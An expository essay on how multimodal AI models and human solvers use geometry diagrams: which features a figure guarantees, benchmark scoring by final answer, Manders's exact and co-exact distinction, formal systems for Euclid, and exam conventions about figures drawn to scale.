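# Do visual math models reason from what a diagram guarantees?

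## What does it mean to use a diagram feature one is not entitled to?

A geometry problem usually consists of a short text and a figure. The figure supplies facts that the text omits, such as which of three points lies in the middle. It also shows things that are true only of that drawing, such as two segments that come out about the same length because of where the illustrator happened to put a point. Geometers have treated these two kinds of information differently since Euclid. A proof may rely on the figure to show that a point lies between two others, but not to show that two segments are equal, even if they are.

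The same issue now arises for multimodal models, which are AI models that take images as well as text as input. Many of them can solve school and competition problems from a picture of the figure and the question. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry task as a mapping from a text and a diagram to a number, a relation or a proof. The model has to identify the points, lines and angles, work out how they are related, match the letters in the text to objects in the figure, and then deduce the answer. A high score on such problems doesn't show whether the model deduced its answers from what the figures guarantee or got them from how the figures happen to look.

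### The inscribed-angle example

Points A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, and angle AOB is labelled 100°. How large is angle ACB?

An inscribed angle such as ACB, which has its vertex on the circle, is half the central angle on the same arc. A and B divide the circle into a minor arc of 100° and a major arc of 260°. Angle ACB measures 50° if C lies on the major arc, because it then opens onto the minor arc, and 130° if C lies on the minor arc. The text allows both positions, so the solver has to get C's position from the figure.

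Working through the proof shows how little the figure has to contribute. OA, OB and OC are radii, so triangles AOC and BOC each have two equal sides and two equal base angles. Write x for the base angle of AOC and y for that of BOC. Their angles at the centre are then 180° − 2x and 180° − 2y. Suppose C sits on the major arc, with O inside triangle ABC. The three angles at O go all the way round, so

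(180° − 2x) + (180° − 2y) + 100° = 360°,

which gives x + y = 50°, and x + y is the angle ACB. With C on the minor arc, the two unlabelled angles at O together make up the labelled one:

(180° − 2x) + (180° − 2y) = 100°,

and x + y = 130°. Everything here follows from the text except the choice of equation, and for that the solver has to look.

A feature of a figure is *permitted* if the problem's text, marks and conventions allow a solver to use it as a premise. In this problem, the 100° label and C's place on the major arc are both permitted. The text doesn't say which arc C is on, so permission to read this from the figure comes from convention, and conventions vary. *MATHVERSE* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 2,612 visual math problems, even includes parallel lines among the features a model should recognise by looking.

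Suppose that triangle ABC looks isosceles in the printed figure, with AC = BC. If C moves a little along the arc, the two sides are no longer equal, but the drawing still fits the problem. A feature is *accidental* if another correct drawing of the same problem could lack it. A solver who takes the equality as given can set x = y in the first equation above, find that each is 25°, and arrive at 50°. The answer is correct, but setting x = y is an *unsupported step*, meaning one that follows neither from the givens nor from permitted features.

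The isosceles assumption causes an error if the question asks for angle CAB instead. It gives 65°, but C can sit anywhere on the major arc, and as it moves, angle CAB takes every value between 0° and 130°. The correct answer is that the problem does not determine the angle.

Ken Manders's *The Euclidean Diagram* introduced terms that help explain why the arc and the equal sides behave differently. A *co-exact* property survives small distortions of the drawing, while an *exact* property does not. If someone draws the circle unevenly and misplaces C by a few millimetres, C will still be on the same side of line AB as O, but no hand drawing can guarantee that AC equals BC. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) lists as co-exact the incidence of points and lines, intersections, the order of points along a line and the containment of one angle in another. Equal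 lengths and equal angles are exact, and *HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026) adds parallelism, tangency and several points lying on one circle. The co-exact properties of a figure make up its *configuration*.

The co-exact features of a diagram are not the same as the permitted ones. The 100° label states an exact fact, which the solver may use because it is written down. The solver may also use the equality of OA and OB, which is exact too, because they are radii. Conversely, suppose the task were to prove that angle ACB is 50° for *every* C on the major arc. The centre's place inside triangle ABC is co-exact, but it is accidental for this task because it holds only while C is on the middle 100° of that 260° arc. When C is nearer to A or B, the centre falls outside the triangle and the angle at C is the difference of x and y instead of their sum, so a proof that covers only the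 case in the picture is incomplete.

A protractor reading can be correct even though the solver isn't entitled to rely on it. On a careful drawing, angle ACB will measure 50°, as it will on every correct drawing with C on the major arc. But the solver can't justify that value by measuring the figure, for two reasons. The first is that measurement is imprecise. *Draw2Think* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that an angle of 89° looks just like one of 90°, though only the 90° angle makes a right triangle. The second is that a single drawing doesn't show which measurements hold in every correct drawing. The solver could measure angle CAB in the same way and get 65°, but that angle changes as C moves along the arc.

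### Not looking, misreading, and using without permission

A model can answer the circle problem, rightly or wrongly, without looking at the circle. It recalls the theorem, halves 100 and writes 50°, which is correct whenever C lies on the major arc. Early models often did this. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the figure from problems whose text fully described it, two models of the time scored higher, Qwen-VL-Max by 5.1 points and InternLM-XComposer2 by 5.6. In a similar comparison in *GeoChallenge* (2026), most models' scores fell without the figure but did not collapse, and some rose. The effect of removing the figure depends heavily on how much of its information is also in the text. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) tested five models released in 2025 on 300 school problems from the Geometry3K collection. The models averaged 13.1% accuracy without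 the figure and 46.9% with it.

A model can also look at the diagram and misread it, for example by placing C on the wrong arc or attaching the 100° to angle ACB. This is a *perception error*. Jaiswal and colleagues estimated how often such errors are the obstacle by taking the geometry problems that a model had failed from the image and giving it a human-written description of the figure instead. LLaMA-4 Maverick then solved 33% of its former failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash 54% and Qwen2.5-VL 72B 58%. For these models, at least, a good part of what looked like weak geometry was poor perception, though some of the recovered problems may owe something to a lucky second attempt.

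Neither description fits a solver who sees that AC and BC are the same length on the page, which they are, and writes "since triangle ABC is isosceles". The solver reads the drawing accurately and reasons correctly from the premise, but was not entitled to assume the premise. Most error classifications have no good category for this mistake. Jaiswal and colleagues distinguish identifying what a diagram contains from deriving an answer from it, and an unlicensed premise doesn't fit clearly into either. In their scheme it would probably count as "conceptual misapplication", along with plain misuse of theorems.

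Whether a step is licensed also depends on what the solver was given. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, verbal descriptions of geometric figures and used GPT-5.4 to check whether selected solutions followed from them. Invented relations were among the common faults. But about 12% of the rejections involved facts about the configuration that the description did not fully settle, and Yue and Qu suspect that the checker was sometimes too strict in these cases. The circle problem could produce such a case, because a solver who has the figure is entitled to state that C is on the major arc, while the same statement is not licensed for a solver who has only the text.

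Readers often can't tell from the written solution which of these things happened. In an example from *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the model VL-Rethinker-72B worked from a central angle of 170°, stated that the inscribed angle BAC subtends the same arc, and invoked the rule that it is therefore half as large, which gives 85°. Had A been on the other arc, the angle would have been 95°. A solver would write the same claim about the arc whether they had checked where A lies or were working from habit after seeing many such figures.

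### How tests score an answer

Most tests ignore the written solution. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an answer key. The tester sends the model each figure and question, the model writes its solution, and a program or a second model extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. For multiple-choice problems, which make up 62% of MathVerse, the letters have to match. Numerical answers have to agree within some tolerance, which Yue and Qu set at one part in a million. The share of problems whose final answer matches the key, regardless of the reasoning, is the model's *final-answer accuracy*. According to Yang and colleagues, existing evaluations mainly check final answers rather than intermediate steps, and Hu and colleagues say much the same about geometry. Matching answers is attractive because it takes little effort and two people scoring the same output will get the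 same result.

When a figure is drawn to scale, a solver can measure any angle whose size could be deduced. For example, if angle AOB is drawn at a true 100° and C is on the major arc, the drawn angle ACB is 50°, as the theorem requires. A solver who proves that the angle is 50° gets one point, but so does one who judges it to be "about 48" and then rounds to a likelier number or picks the nearest of four options. A tight numerical tolerance does little to prevent this, since school problems so often have round answers. A route like this, which earns credit while avoiding the reasoning the test is meant to assess, is a *shortcut*.

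Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, used a method from the psychology of perception to test whether models can judge angles and other visual properties by eye. They showed GPT-5.5 a single line or angle on a blank canvas and asked for a number representing its size, then showed it a second one and asked for a number on the same scale. They used 48 such pairs for each visual property. They then fitted a power law to the replies, in which the estimate grows as the true size raised to an exponent α. If α is 1, an angle twice as large gets an estimate twice as large. The fitted values of α for lengths, areas and angles were between 0.985 and 1.001.

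That is impressively close to linear, but the exponent only describes how estimates scale, and a model could have a perfect one while its individual readings scatter. Yang and Chen also replaced an angle estimate with 360° minus that estimate whenever the replacement was closer to the truth, so reporting the wrong side of an angle doesn't worsen the fit. In the circle problem, mixing up the two sides is the serious mistake. Still, telling 50° from 130° doesn't take much precision, so judging by eye has to count as a real option for a current model.

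Some systems measure openly. Hu and colleagues connected Gemini 3 Flash to GeoGebra, a program that lets users build a figure from exact relations, such as "perpendicular to", and then query any length or angle. On one problem the model alone answered 105°, but with the software it rebuilt the figure and read off the correct answer, 75°. Across their benchmarks, between 74% and 91% of the correct answers obtained this way used at least one value returned by the software. These measurements are much better founded than estimates made by eye, because the relations in the rebuilt figure hold exactly. But like protractor readings, they can still reflect features of a particular drawing that the problem doesn't guarantee. If the model rebuilds the circle problem and happens to place C symmetrically, GeoGebra will return exactly 65° for angle CAB.

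Final-answer accuracy gives all of these the same credit, and on older tests it has little room left to improve. Without any software, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.2% on 601 Geometry3K problems in Hu and colleagues' baseline run. That score shows that the model gets the answers, but not how it gets them. Zhang and colleagues had already examined this in 2024 by having the steps of GPT-4V's solutions graded as well as the answers. On the version of the problems with the fullest text, they estimated that 15.3% of solutions had a correct answer but partly or wholly incorrect reasoning. The estimate is rough because GPT-4V also did the grading, and "incorrect" includes arithmetic slips as well as other errors.

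When a figure is not to scale, measurement and deduction give different answers. If angle AOB is drawn at 80° but labeled 100°, measuring angle ACB with a protractor gives 40°, while the theorem gives 50°.

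## How do scholars of diagrams separate guaranteed features from accidental ones?

The rule against measuring a figure relates to a problem about proof that commentators on Euclid have discussed since antiquity. A geometer draws one triangle, reasons about it, and concludes something about all triangles. But any triangle on paper is acute, right or obtuse, and its sides have particular lengths. The problem is to explain why the conclusion should hold for triangles that look different.

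The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) recounts an influential answer that Proclus gave in the fifth century. Suppose a geometer bisects an angle that happens to be drawn as a right angle. Proclus argued that if the proof doesn't use the fact that the angle is right, it applies equally to every other angle. George Berkeley made the same argument in 1710. The geometer always has some particular triangle in view but never mentions its details in the proof, so the proof holds for triangles in general. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), emphasised construction. The geometer builds a figure to fit a concept such as "triangle", and whatever follows from the general conditions of that construction must be true of everything the concept covers.

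These answers explain why a good proof is general, but they don't give a reliable way to catch a bad one. Berkeley's version is the easiest for a bad proof to satisfy, because a proof can depend on a detail without mentioning it. For example, if D is the foot of the perpendicular from A to the line BC in a triangle ABC, a proof might naturally state that BC = BD + DC. The equation doesn't mention the triangle's shape, but it fails when the angle at B is obtuse, because D then lies beyond B and BC = DC − BD.

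### Manders's division of labour

Ken Manders asked what Euclid takes from his figures. His answer, *The Euclidean Diagram*, circulated as a manuscript from the 1990s and appeared in print in 2008. Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, describe it as a key point in the development of the philosophy of mathematical practice. In Manders's account, a geometer may infer an exact claim, such as an equality, only from earlier entries in the text, but may rely on the figure for a co-exact claim, such as that one angle contains another.

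For example, Proposition 16 of Euclid's first book states that if side BC of a triangle ABC is extended to a point D, the exterior angle ACD is larger than the angle at A. Euclid marks the midpoint E of AC, draws BE, and continues it for the same distance to F, so that BE = EF. He then joins F to C. Triangles ABE and CFE have two pairs of equal sides, and the angles between those sides are equal because they are vertically opposite, so the triangles are congruent. The angle at A therefore equals angle ECF. Euclid justifies each of these equalities by the construction or by an earlier proposition. But he infers that angle ACD is greater than angle ACF from the figure, where CF runs inside angle ACD.

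The equality is exact and the containment is co-exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the containment as the proof's only appeal to the figure. Avigad and colleagues find a second, because the reader must also look at the figure to see that the two angles at E are vertically opposite. That is also co-exact, so both accounts are consistent with Manders's rule.

Manders explains the rule in terms of agreement. Two people looking at the same rough sketch will nearly always agree on whether CF lies inside the angle, and the practice has ways to settle the matter if they don't. It has no comparable way to settle whether two separate lengths on the page are exactly equal. Manders thought that if geometers were allowed to read equalities from figures, they would have disputes that nobody could resolve.

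In Manders's account, co-exact features are safe to rely on only while the figure remains representative, and a construction can change that. A sketch of an acute triangle shares its co-exact features with every other triangle, because every triangle consists of three segments that enclose a region. Once the geometer drops a perpendicular from A to meet line BC at D, the sketch is no longer representative, because D falls between B and C in this triangle but outside them in some others. The proof then has to branch into cases. Manders also gives a role to objections, which critics use to test a demonstration. Drawing an obtuse triangle with D outside segment BC is a good objection to the claim that BC = BD + DC.

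Proofs by contradiction are a harder test for any theory of figures, because their figures depict things that can't exist. Dal Magro and Valente (2021), in *On the representational role of Euclidean diagrams*, list more than twenty such proofs among the 85 in Books I and III. In Proposition 10 of Book III, Euclid shows that two different circles cannot cross at more than two points. The figure has two closed curves that do cross at more than two points, so at least one can't be a circle. The proof takes three of the crossings, A, B and C, and the centre P of one circle. PA, PB and PC are equal because they are radii. These three equal lines also run from P to the other circle, so P must be its centre too, but an earlier proposition shows that two crossing circles can't have the same centre.

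The misshapen curve causes no problem for a reader who follows Manders's division, taking from the figure only that the curves cross at A, B and C, and from the text that both are circles. Anyone who treats the figure as a literal picture of what the text describes will struggle to explain this case, because no picture could fit the text.

### Why surviving distortion is not enough

Avigad and colleagues give an even simpler example than the dropped perpendicular. Let a and b be different points on a line L. Let c and d lie on opposite sides of L, and let e be the point where the line through c and d crosses L. Then e must lie between c and d, but it need not lie between a and b, so a proof may not use that second co-exact feature even if the diagram shows it.

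If a is at (0, 0), b at (2, 0), c at (1, 1) and d at (1, −1), the crossing point e is at (1, 0), which is between a and b and also between c and d. Moving c to (5, 1) and d to (5, −1) gives another drawing that fits the description. In this one, e is at (5, 0), which is still between c and d but outside the segment from a to b. A geometer may therefore infer that e is between c and d, but not that it is between a and b.

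Both facts are co-exact in the original drawing, so Manders's distinction can't separate them. Studying the drawing more closely doesn't help either, because its four points form a symmetrical cross. A quarter turn of the page moves the guarantee from the upright pair to the level pair, but the drawing looks the same apart from its letters. The difference comes from the description, which places c and d on opposite sides of the line ab but leaves open where a and b lie relative to the line cd.

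The position of e between a and b is co-exact but accidental, like the position of the centre inside triangle ABC in the inscribed-angle problem. Telling whether a feature is guaranteed requires knowing how the figure was constructed as well as how it looks. Three formal systems turn this requirement into exact rules, and their designers made quite different choices.

### Miller's cases and Mumma's single diagram

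Miller (2001), in *A Diagrammatic Formal System for Euclidean Geometry*, built a system called FG whose basic objects are diagrams instead of sentences. Lines in FG don't have to be straight, because only the arrangement matters. Whenever a prover adds a line or a circle, FG produces every topologically different diagram that could result, and the proof has to deal with all of them. A feature is guaranteed if it appears in every case. In the example above, e could fall before a, on a, between a and b, on b, or beyond b. It lies between c and d in all five diagrams, so that feature is guaranteed, but it lies between a and b in only one.

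This is safe, but Miller acknowledges in *The Philosophical and Pedagogical Implications of a Computerized Diagrammatic System* that the number of diagrams produced by one step can grow exponentially with the number of objects already in the diagram. Some of those diagrams can't be drawn with straight lines and true circles, and removing them is too hard computationally to be feasible in general. He suggests that a student might follow a single branch to get the idea of a proof, but admits that this illustrates the theorem without proving it.

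Euclid hardly ever works through cases in this way, and John Mumma wanted a system closer to Euclid's practice. *Proofs, pictures, and euclid* (Mumma, 2010) presents one called Eu, in which the prover works from a particular diagram on a grid of dots, with lines that are actually straight. The prover first carries out the construction, then must derive by separate rules whatever the proof uses about the new objects. In the example, the prover could see from the start that e lies between a and b, but couldn't use this because the rules are meant to allow only what holds generally.

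The original rules of Eu allowed a prover to derive contradictions. *On the Inconsistency of Mumma's Eu* (Miller, 2012) shows this with two diagrams that agree in all their co-exact features. When the prover extends the same segment in both, it meets a neighbouring line differently in each. Eu lets a prover replace a diagram with an equivalent one, so a prover can start from one diagram, derive both outcomes, and reach a contradiction. Miller considered a stricter definition of equivalence but found that another construction would then cause the same problem. He thought the underlying fault was that Eu couldn't branch into cases. He also showed that the system was too weak in other respects, since a prover couldn't construct a line parallel to a given line through a given point (Proposition 31 of Book I).

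Mumma (2019), in *The Eu Approach to Formalizing Euclid*, treated these as technical problems and proposed remedies. But the difficulty in Miller's example doesn't depend on the details of Eu. The same construction step can give different results in two figures that match in every co-exact respect, so a proof system has to either branch into cases at that step or not allow the result to be inferred.

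### The rules of system E

Mumma also designed system E, with Jeremy Avigad and Edward Dean. They removed the drawing and used "diagram" to mean the facts that the construction supplies and everything that follows directly from them.

The objects are points, lines and circles. The diagrammatic relations cover a point's being on a line or circle, inside a circle, at a circle's centre, or between two other points. They also cover two points' being on the same side of a line, and lines or circles crossing one another. Separately, there are lengths, angles and areas, which a prover can add and compare. Three kinds of inference connect these facts:

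- A *diagrammatic* inference goes from positions to positions. When b lies between a and c, for example, any point between a and b must also lie between a and c.
- A *metric* inference goes from magnitudes to magnitudes. If two lengths both equal a third, they equal each other.
- A *transfer* inference goes between positions and magnitudes. If b is between a and c, then ab + bc = ac. In the other direction, if a is the centre of a circle through b, and ac = ab, then c is on the circle.

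Euclid's parallel postulate is also a transfer rule, because it lets us infer from a fact about the size of two angles that two lines meet.

Proposition 1 of Book I, the construction of an equilateral triangle on a segment ab, uses all three kinds of inference. Euclid draws one circle with centre a through b, and another with centre b through a. Each circle has one of the two points on it and the other inside it, so by a diagrammatic rule the circles cross. If c is a crossing point, two transfer inferences give ac = ab and bc = ba, because each pair are radii of the same circle. It follows by a metric inference that all three sides are equal.

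The rules also give the right answers about e. One rule says that if two lines cross at a point, and two other points on one line are not on the same side of the other line, then the crossing point is between those two points. The points c and d meet this condition, so e is between them. To put e between a and b by the same rule, the prover would need a and b to lie on opposite sides of the line cd, and nothing in the construction guarantees that.

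Avigad and colleagues also had to decide how much a prover may conclude in one step. Their "direct consequences" are the facts a prover can reach by chaining the diagrammatic rules, including their contrapositives, without splitting into cases. Suppose that C follows from A and B together, and also from A without B. Then C follows from A by ordinary logic, since B is either true or false. But C is not a direct consequence of A, because reaching it requires a split into two cases. E still allows the prover to make that split as an explicit part of the proof.

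This is a reasonable account of what it means to read something off a figure. The time a computer needs to decide whether a diagrammatic fact is a direct consequence grows only as a power of n, the number of points, lines and circles. Allowing case splits makes the general problem NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Avigad and colleagues show that E is *sound* and *complete* for ruler-and-compass constructions. Soundness means that everything provable in E is true wherever such constructions are possible. Completeness means that every statement true in all those settings has a proof in E, provided it has roughly the form "given points, lines and circles arranged in this way, one can construct others arranged in that way". Completeness doesn't cover every truth about the ordinary plane. For example, every angle has lines that divide it into three equal parts,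 but a ruler and compass can't always construct them, and Miller points out that no system based on such constructions can prove that they exist.

Soundness and completeness also do not show that E captures Euclid's way of reasoning, because many sets of one-step rules would have both properties. Avigad and colleagues rely on a comparison with the proofs in the first four books of the *Elements* to support that claim.

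### The proof that every triangle is isosceles

An old false proof relies on a position taken from a figure. In a triangle ABC, the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC at a point P. The perpendiculars from P to the other two sides meet line AB at Q and line AC at R.

Triangles APQ and APR have right angles at Q and R, equal angles at A, and the side AP in common, so they are congruent. This gives AQ = AR and PQ = PR. Because P is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, PB = PC. The right triangles PQB and PRC now have equal hypotenuses and one pair of equal legs, so they are congruent too, and QB = RC. Therefore

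AB = AQ + QB = AR + RC = AC,

and the triangle is isosceles.

The proof's figure shows P inside the triangle, Q on side AB and R on side AC. The equalities between the separate pieces are all correct. The mistake is in one of the plus signs, as an example with coordinates shows.

Let B = (0, 0), C = (4, 0) and A = (1, 3). The perpendicular bisector of BC is the line x = 2. The bisector of angle A meets it at about (2, −1.24), which is below BC and so outside the triangle. The distances AQ and AR are both about 3.70, and QB and RC are both about 0.54, just as the proof requires. But AB is only about 3.16 long, so Q lies about 0.54 beyond B. AC is about 4.24 long, so R lies on the side itself. The correct equations are

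AB = AQ − QB ≈ 3.70 − 0.54 = 3.16,

AC = AR + RC ≈ 3.70 + 0.54 = 4.24.

The proof needs to establish the position of each foot, not just that P is outside. If someone redraws the figure with P below BC and *both* feet beyond the ends of their sides, then AB = AQ − QB and AC = AR − RC, and the triangle comes out isosceles again.

A prover using system E would have to stop at the addition. The transfer rule gives AB = AQ + QB only if Q is between A and B, but the construction guarantees only that Q is on the line AB, so the prover has to consider separate cases. Half of angle A is less than a right angle, so neither foot can fall on the far side of A. If both feet lie on their sides of the triangle, or both lie beyond them, then AB = AC. They are also equal if a foot is exactly at B or C, since QB and RC are then both zero. The argument then validly proves a different result, that if AB and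 AC are unequal, one foot lies on its side of the triangle and the other lies beyond the end of its side.

The fallacy relies on an incorrectly drawn figure, so it doesn't show that figures are unreliable even for positions. If AB and AC are unequal, P always lies on the circle through A, B and C, halfway along the arc BC opposite A, because equal angles at A cut off equal arcs. P is therefore outside the triangle in every correct drawing, and careful work with a ruler and compass would show it there.

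In the example, the true bisector leans about 13.3° from the vertical. Drawn at 18.5°, it would cross the line x = 2 just inside the triangle. An error of about 5° is easy to make freehand, and a smaller one would be enough if the triangle were closer to isosceles. Co-exact properties survive small distortions, but what counts as small varies from figure to figure. Manders allowed for this by requiring that constructions control the diagram. He used "diagram discipline" for the skill that lets others trust a trained geometer's lines and circles to be roughly what they should be.

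### Objections, and the view that figures prove nothing

One objection to Manders's account is that Euclid doesn't always keep to the limits that sound use of figures requires. In Proposition 9 of Book I, he bisects an angle with vertex A by marking equal lengths AD and AE on its sides, building an equilateral triangle DEF, and joining A to F. He relies on the figure for the claim that F falls inside the angle. Avigad and colleagues note that a proof in the formal system E would have to show that F can't fall on or outside the angle's sides. This is the same kind of omission as in the isosceles proof, except that the assumption is true. Proposition 35 is a worse case because it concerns the areas of any two parallelograms on the same base and between the same parallels, but Euclid's argument covers only one arrangement of their upper sides, and the others need different arguments.

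Thomas Heath, Euclid's translator, observed that Euclid tends to prove the hardest case and leave the rest to the reader. Diagram discipline may justify omitting a case in Proposition 9, since F could fall outside the angle only if someone had drawn the circles very badly, but it can't justify omitting cases in Proposition 35, where a perfectly drawn figure may show any of them. Avigad and colleagues concede that their rules correspond better to the critical standards of Proclus, who supplied missing cases for both propositions, than to Euclid's own text. That seems right, and it means that Manders's rule describes the kind of information Euclid takes from figures better than how thoroughly he checks it.

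A more basic objection concerns the circles in Proposition 1. Euclid gives no argument that they cross. Manders would count the crossing as co-exact, so the geometer may read it from the figure. But if a is at (0, 0) and b is at (1, 0), the upper crossing point is at (1/2, √3/2), and √3/2 is not a ratio of whole numbers. In a plane containing only points with rational coordinates, the two circles would pass through each other without having a point in common. A drawing of that plane would look exactly like a drawing of the ordinary one, so the figure can't guarantee that the crossing point exists. System E repairs the proof with an explicit rule that guarantees the point, but a critic of figures would also have recommended adding such a rule.

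In a 1902 passage that Harriss and Stange quote, Bertrand Russell argued that a valid proof still holds when nobody draws a figure, and that many of Euclid's early proofs fail this test. The idea goes back at least to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote in 1704 that "it is not the figures which furnish the proof with geometers". For Leibniz, a proof rests on definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and the figure only makes the meaning easier to grasp and holds the reader's attention. Moritz Pasch put this into practice in 1882 with an axiomatic geometry that made no appeal to figures. In 1927 Henry Forder called figures "a prop to human infirmity" in a textbook on the foundations of geometry that Miller cites as typical of its time.

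Miller defends diagrams by proposing that an informal method of proof is sound exactly when someone can devise a formal system into which its proofs always translate correctly. He offers his own system as evidence that Euclid's use of diagrams meets this standard. In his doctoral thesis, Jesse Norman argues that reasoning with Euclid's diagrams can justify a belief without any special faculty of intuition. The dispute continues. Harriss and Stange note that in 2023 the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli still felt the need to argue forcefully that diagrams can help prove a result.

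System E gives some support to each side. It shows that Euclid's use of figures follows definite rules, which one wouldn't expect from Russell's criticism. But the system contains no figures, so a follower of Leibniz could say that the proofs now depend on the rules. Avigad and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute. They set out which inferences Euclid treats as basic and leave open why people find them so much easier with a drawing.

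If figures do contribute to proofs, we still need to know what they represent. Dal Magro and Valente reject the idea that a figure is a literal instance of what the text describes, because proofs by contradiction describe figures that cannot exist. They also consider Danielle Macbeth's proposal that a drawn circle stands for an ideal one because the parts of both are related in the same way, whether or not the two look alike. They object that this misses how directly a figure presents co-exact features. When two drawn curves cross, the geometer can see the crossing on the page. They suggest that Euclid's diagrams are *samples* of co-exact features, as a tailor's swatch is a sample of a cloth's colour and weave but not of the size of the roll. The comparison fits Manders's rule well, but it helps less with the points a, b, c, d and e, where the reader would also need to know which of the visible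 co-exact features the diagram is a sample of.

Avigad and colleagues suggest reading the proofs in the *Elements* with the figures covered, an experiment that bears on Leibniz's claim. It is usually easy to reconstruct the figure from the words, and an extra phrase will supply any missing detail. In Proposition 10 of Book I, for example, only the figure shows that the point d is where the bisector of an angle meets the opposite side. The experiment turns out differently for the inscribed-angle problem, whose text leaves open which arc C lies on. An extra phrase would fix that too, but until someone adds it, the figure is part of the statement of the problem.

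## What may a solver read off the figure in a test problem?

Test problems often give some facts only in the figure. *Geoparsing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example from PGPS9K, a collection of about 9,000 plane geometry problems. In it, triangle ABC is similar to triangle DEF, BG is an altitude of ABC, and EH is an altitude of DEF. Given that BG = 3, BF = 4, FC = 2 and CE = 1, the solver must find the length of FH.

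In the figure, B, F, C and E lie on one line in that order, but the text doesn't mention this. If we rely on the figure, BC = 4 + 2 = 6 and EF = 2 + 1 = 3, so triangle DEF is half the size of ABC and EH = 1.5. Triangle EHF has a right angle at H, so FH = √(3² − 1.5²) ≈ 2.60. But the text would still be true if E lay between F and C. Then EF would be 2 − 1 = 1, triangle DEF would be a sixth of the size of ABC, EH would be 0.5, and FH would be about 0.87.

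The text does not specify that E lies beyond C, so a proof about all figures that fit the text could not use that position. In this problem, the solver may read it off the figure because the figure is part of the question.

### Illustration or premise

A figure printed with a theorem only illustrates it, and the proof must cover every case the wording allows. An exam question "about the figure shown" covers only the arrangements that fit the text and share the figure's configuration, so a solver may use that configuration as a premise even if no construction guarantees it.

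The false proof that every triangle is isosceles fails as a proof about all triangles because nothing guarantees that both feet, Q and R, lie on the sides as drawn. But suppose an exam printed the same figure and asked students to show that AB = AC in the triangle shown. Under this reading, the positions of Q and R would be given, so AB = AQ + QB and AC = AR + RC would be legitimate steps. The argument would be valid and its conclusion true, since only isosceles triangles fit both the text and the figure. If the printed triangle looked lopsided, it just wouldn't be drawn to scale.

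Phrases such as "as shown" or "in the figure above" indicate that the figure is a premise. The PGPS9K problem has no such phrase, so the solver has to notice that the text alone doesn't determine the answer.

### What exams allow

The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has unusually detailed rules about figures. *Mathematical Conventions* (2010), published by ETS, which runs the test, warns that geometric figures are "not necessarily drawn to scale", so test-takers shouldn't assume that lengths and angles are as they appear. They should assume that lines shown as straight are straight, that points on a line or curve are in the order shown, and that all objects are in the relative positions shown. In the circle problem, these rules let the solver read off the figure that C is on the major arc. They would also let the solver assume that the centre is inside triangle ABC, which was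 accidental when the task was to prove the result for every C on that arc.

In an ETS example, triangle ABC has a point D on side AC. A small square marks the angle at B as a right angle, and segment BD splits off an angle of x° from it. Test-takers may assume that D is between A and C, that AD < AC, and that x < 90. They cannot assume that AD > DC, that angles BAD and BDA are equal, or that triangle ABD has a larger area than triangle DBC, although the figure is consistent with all of these.

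Anyone who accepts the order of the points can infer that AD < AC, because AD is part of AC. Euclid likewise infers from a containment that one angle is larger than another. To conclude that AD > DC, however, the solver would have to compare two separate lengths by eye. A rule that allowed every feature that survives small distortions would miss this difference and allow both inequalities, since if AD is visibly longer than DC, it will still be longer after a slight redrawing.

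Straightness is an exact property by the usual definition, because hardly anyone would notice if the line from A to C bent by half a degree at D. ETS still tells solvers to rely on it, so they can infer that angles ADB and BDC add up to exactly 180°. The convention has to justify that conclusion, since eyesight couldn't.

ETS applies the opposite rule to coordinate systems, which it says are drawn to scale, so test-takers may read, estimate or compare quantities from them. ETS also lets test-takers assume that a polygon is convex if the question describes it only in words.

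The GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, differs from the GRE on scale. *Are Geometry Figures Drawn to Scale on the GMAT?*, by the test-preparation company Target Test Prep, quotes directions saying that figures in the exam's problem-solving questions "are drawn as accurately as possible", with exceptions noted. The directions also guarantee the order of points and state that lines that look jagged are straight. Target Test Prep concludes that a figure drawn to scale is useful for visual approximation. If so, a student who can't solve a problem but sees that an angle is clearly acute may reasonably cross out the obtuse options. On the GRE, the same student would be ignoring the instruction to use geometric reasoning instead of estimates. Whether judging by eye counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on the exam.

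New York's education department (NYSED, 2024) told students taking its August 2024 geometry exam to use the information provided and warned that diagrams might not be to scale. The directions for the first written-answer part don't mention the order of points or the straightness of lines, so students have to rely on what they learned in class. A correct number with no work shown earns only one of the two credits, which discourages students from measuring the diagram in a way that an answer key alone can't.

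### Marks, and what teachers let students assume

Marks on a figure can also give exact facts. A small square means a right angle, matching hash marks mean equal segments, matching arcs mean equal angles, and matching arrows mean parallel lines. Dimmel and Herbst (2015) point out in *The Semiotic Structure of Geometry Diagrams* that an angle marked with a square is a right angle whether or not it looks like one. The mark is equivalent to a statement in the text.

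In 1902, Baker proposed symbols that would let students read a theorem and its proof directly off the diagram, such as a small quadrant for a right angle and a dotted S-shaped line linking two parallels. Dimmel and Herbst later studied 2,300 diagrams about triangles from 22 American high school textbooks published between 1913 and 2001. The share of a book's diagrams with at least one property that was marked but not stated in the accompanying text rose with the year of publication (correlation 0.77). The share with a property that was stated in the text but not marked fell (correlation −0.84). In the later books, then, a student who read only the text would more often miss premises given in the figure.

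A solver still has to interpret the marks. Dimmel and Herbst note that a 1923 textbook showed equal angles with hash marks on single arcs, while other books used sets of arcs. An arrow may mean that two lines are parallel, that a stroke continues as a line or ray, or that something rotates.

A mark can also record a conclusion instead of a given. *ENDER* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for teaching proofs that adds each mark to the diagram when the proof reaches the corresponding statement. When a student proves that two segments are equal, for example, the program puts hash marks on them. Someone who copied the finished diagram and treated every mark as given would be assuming what the proof was meant to establish.

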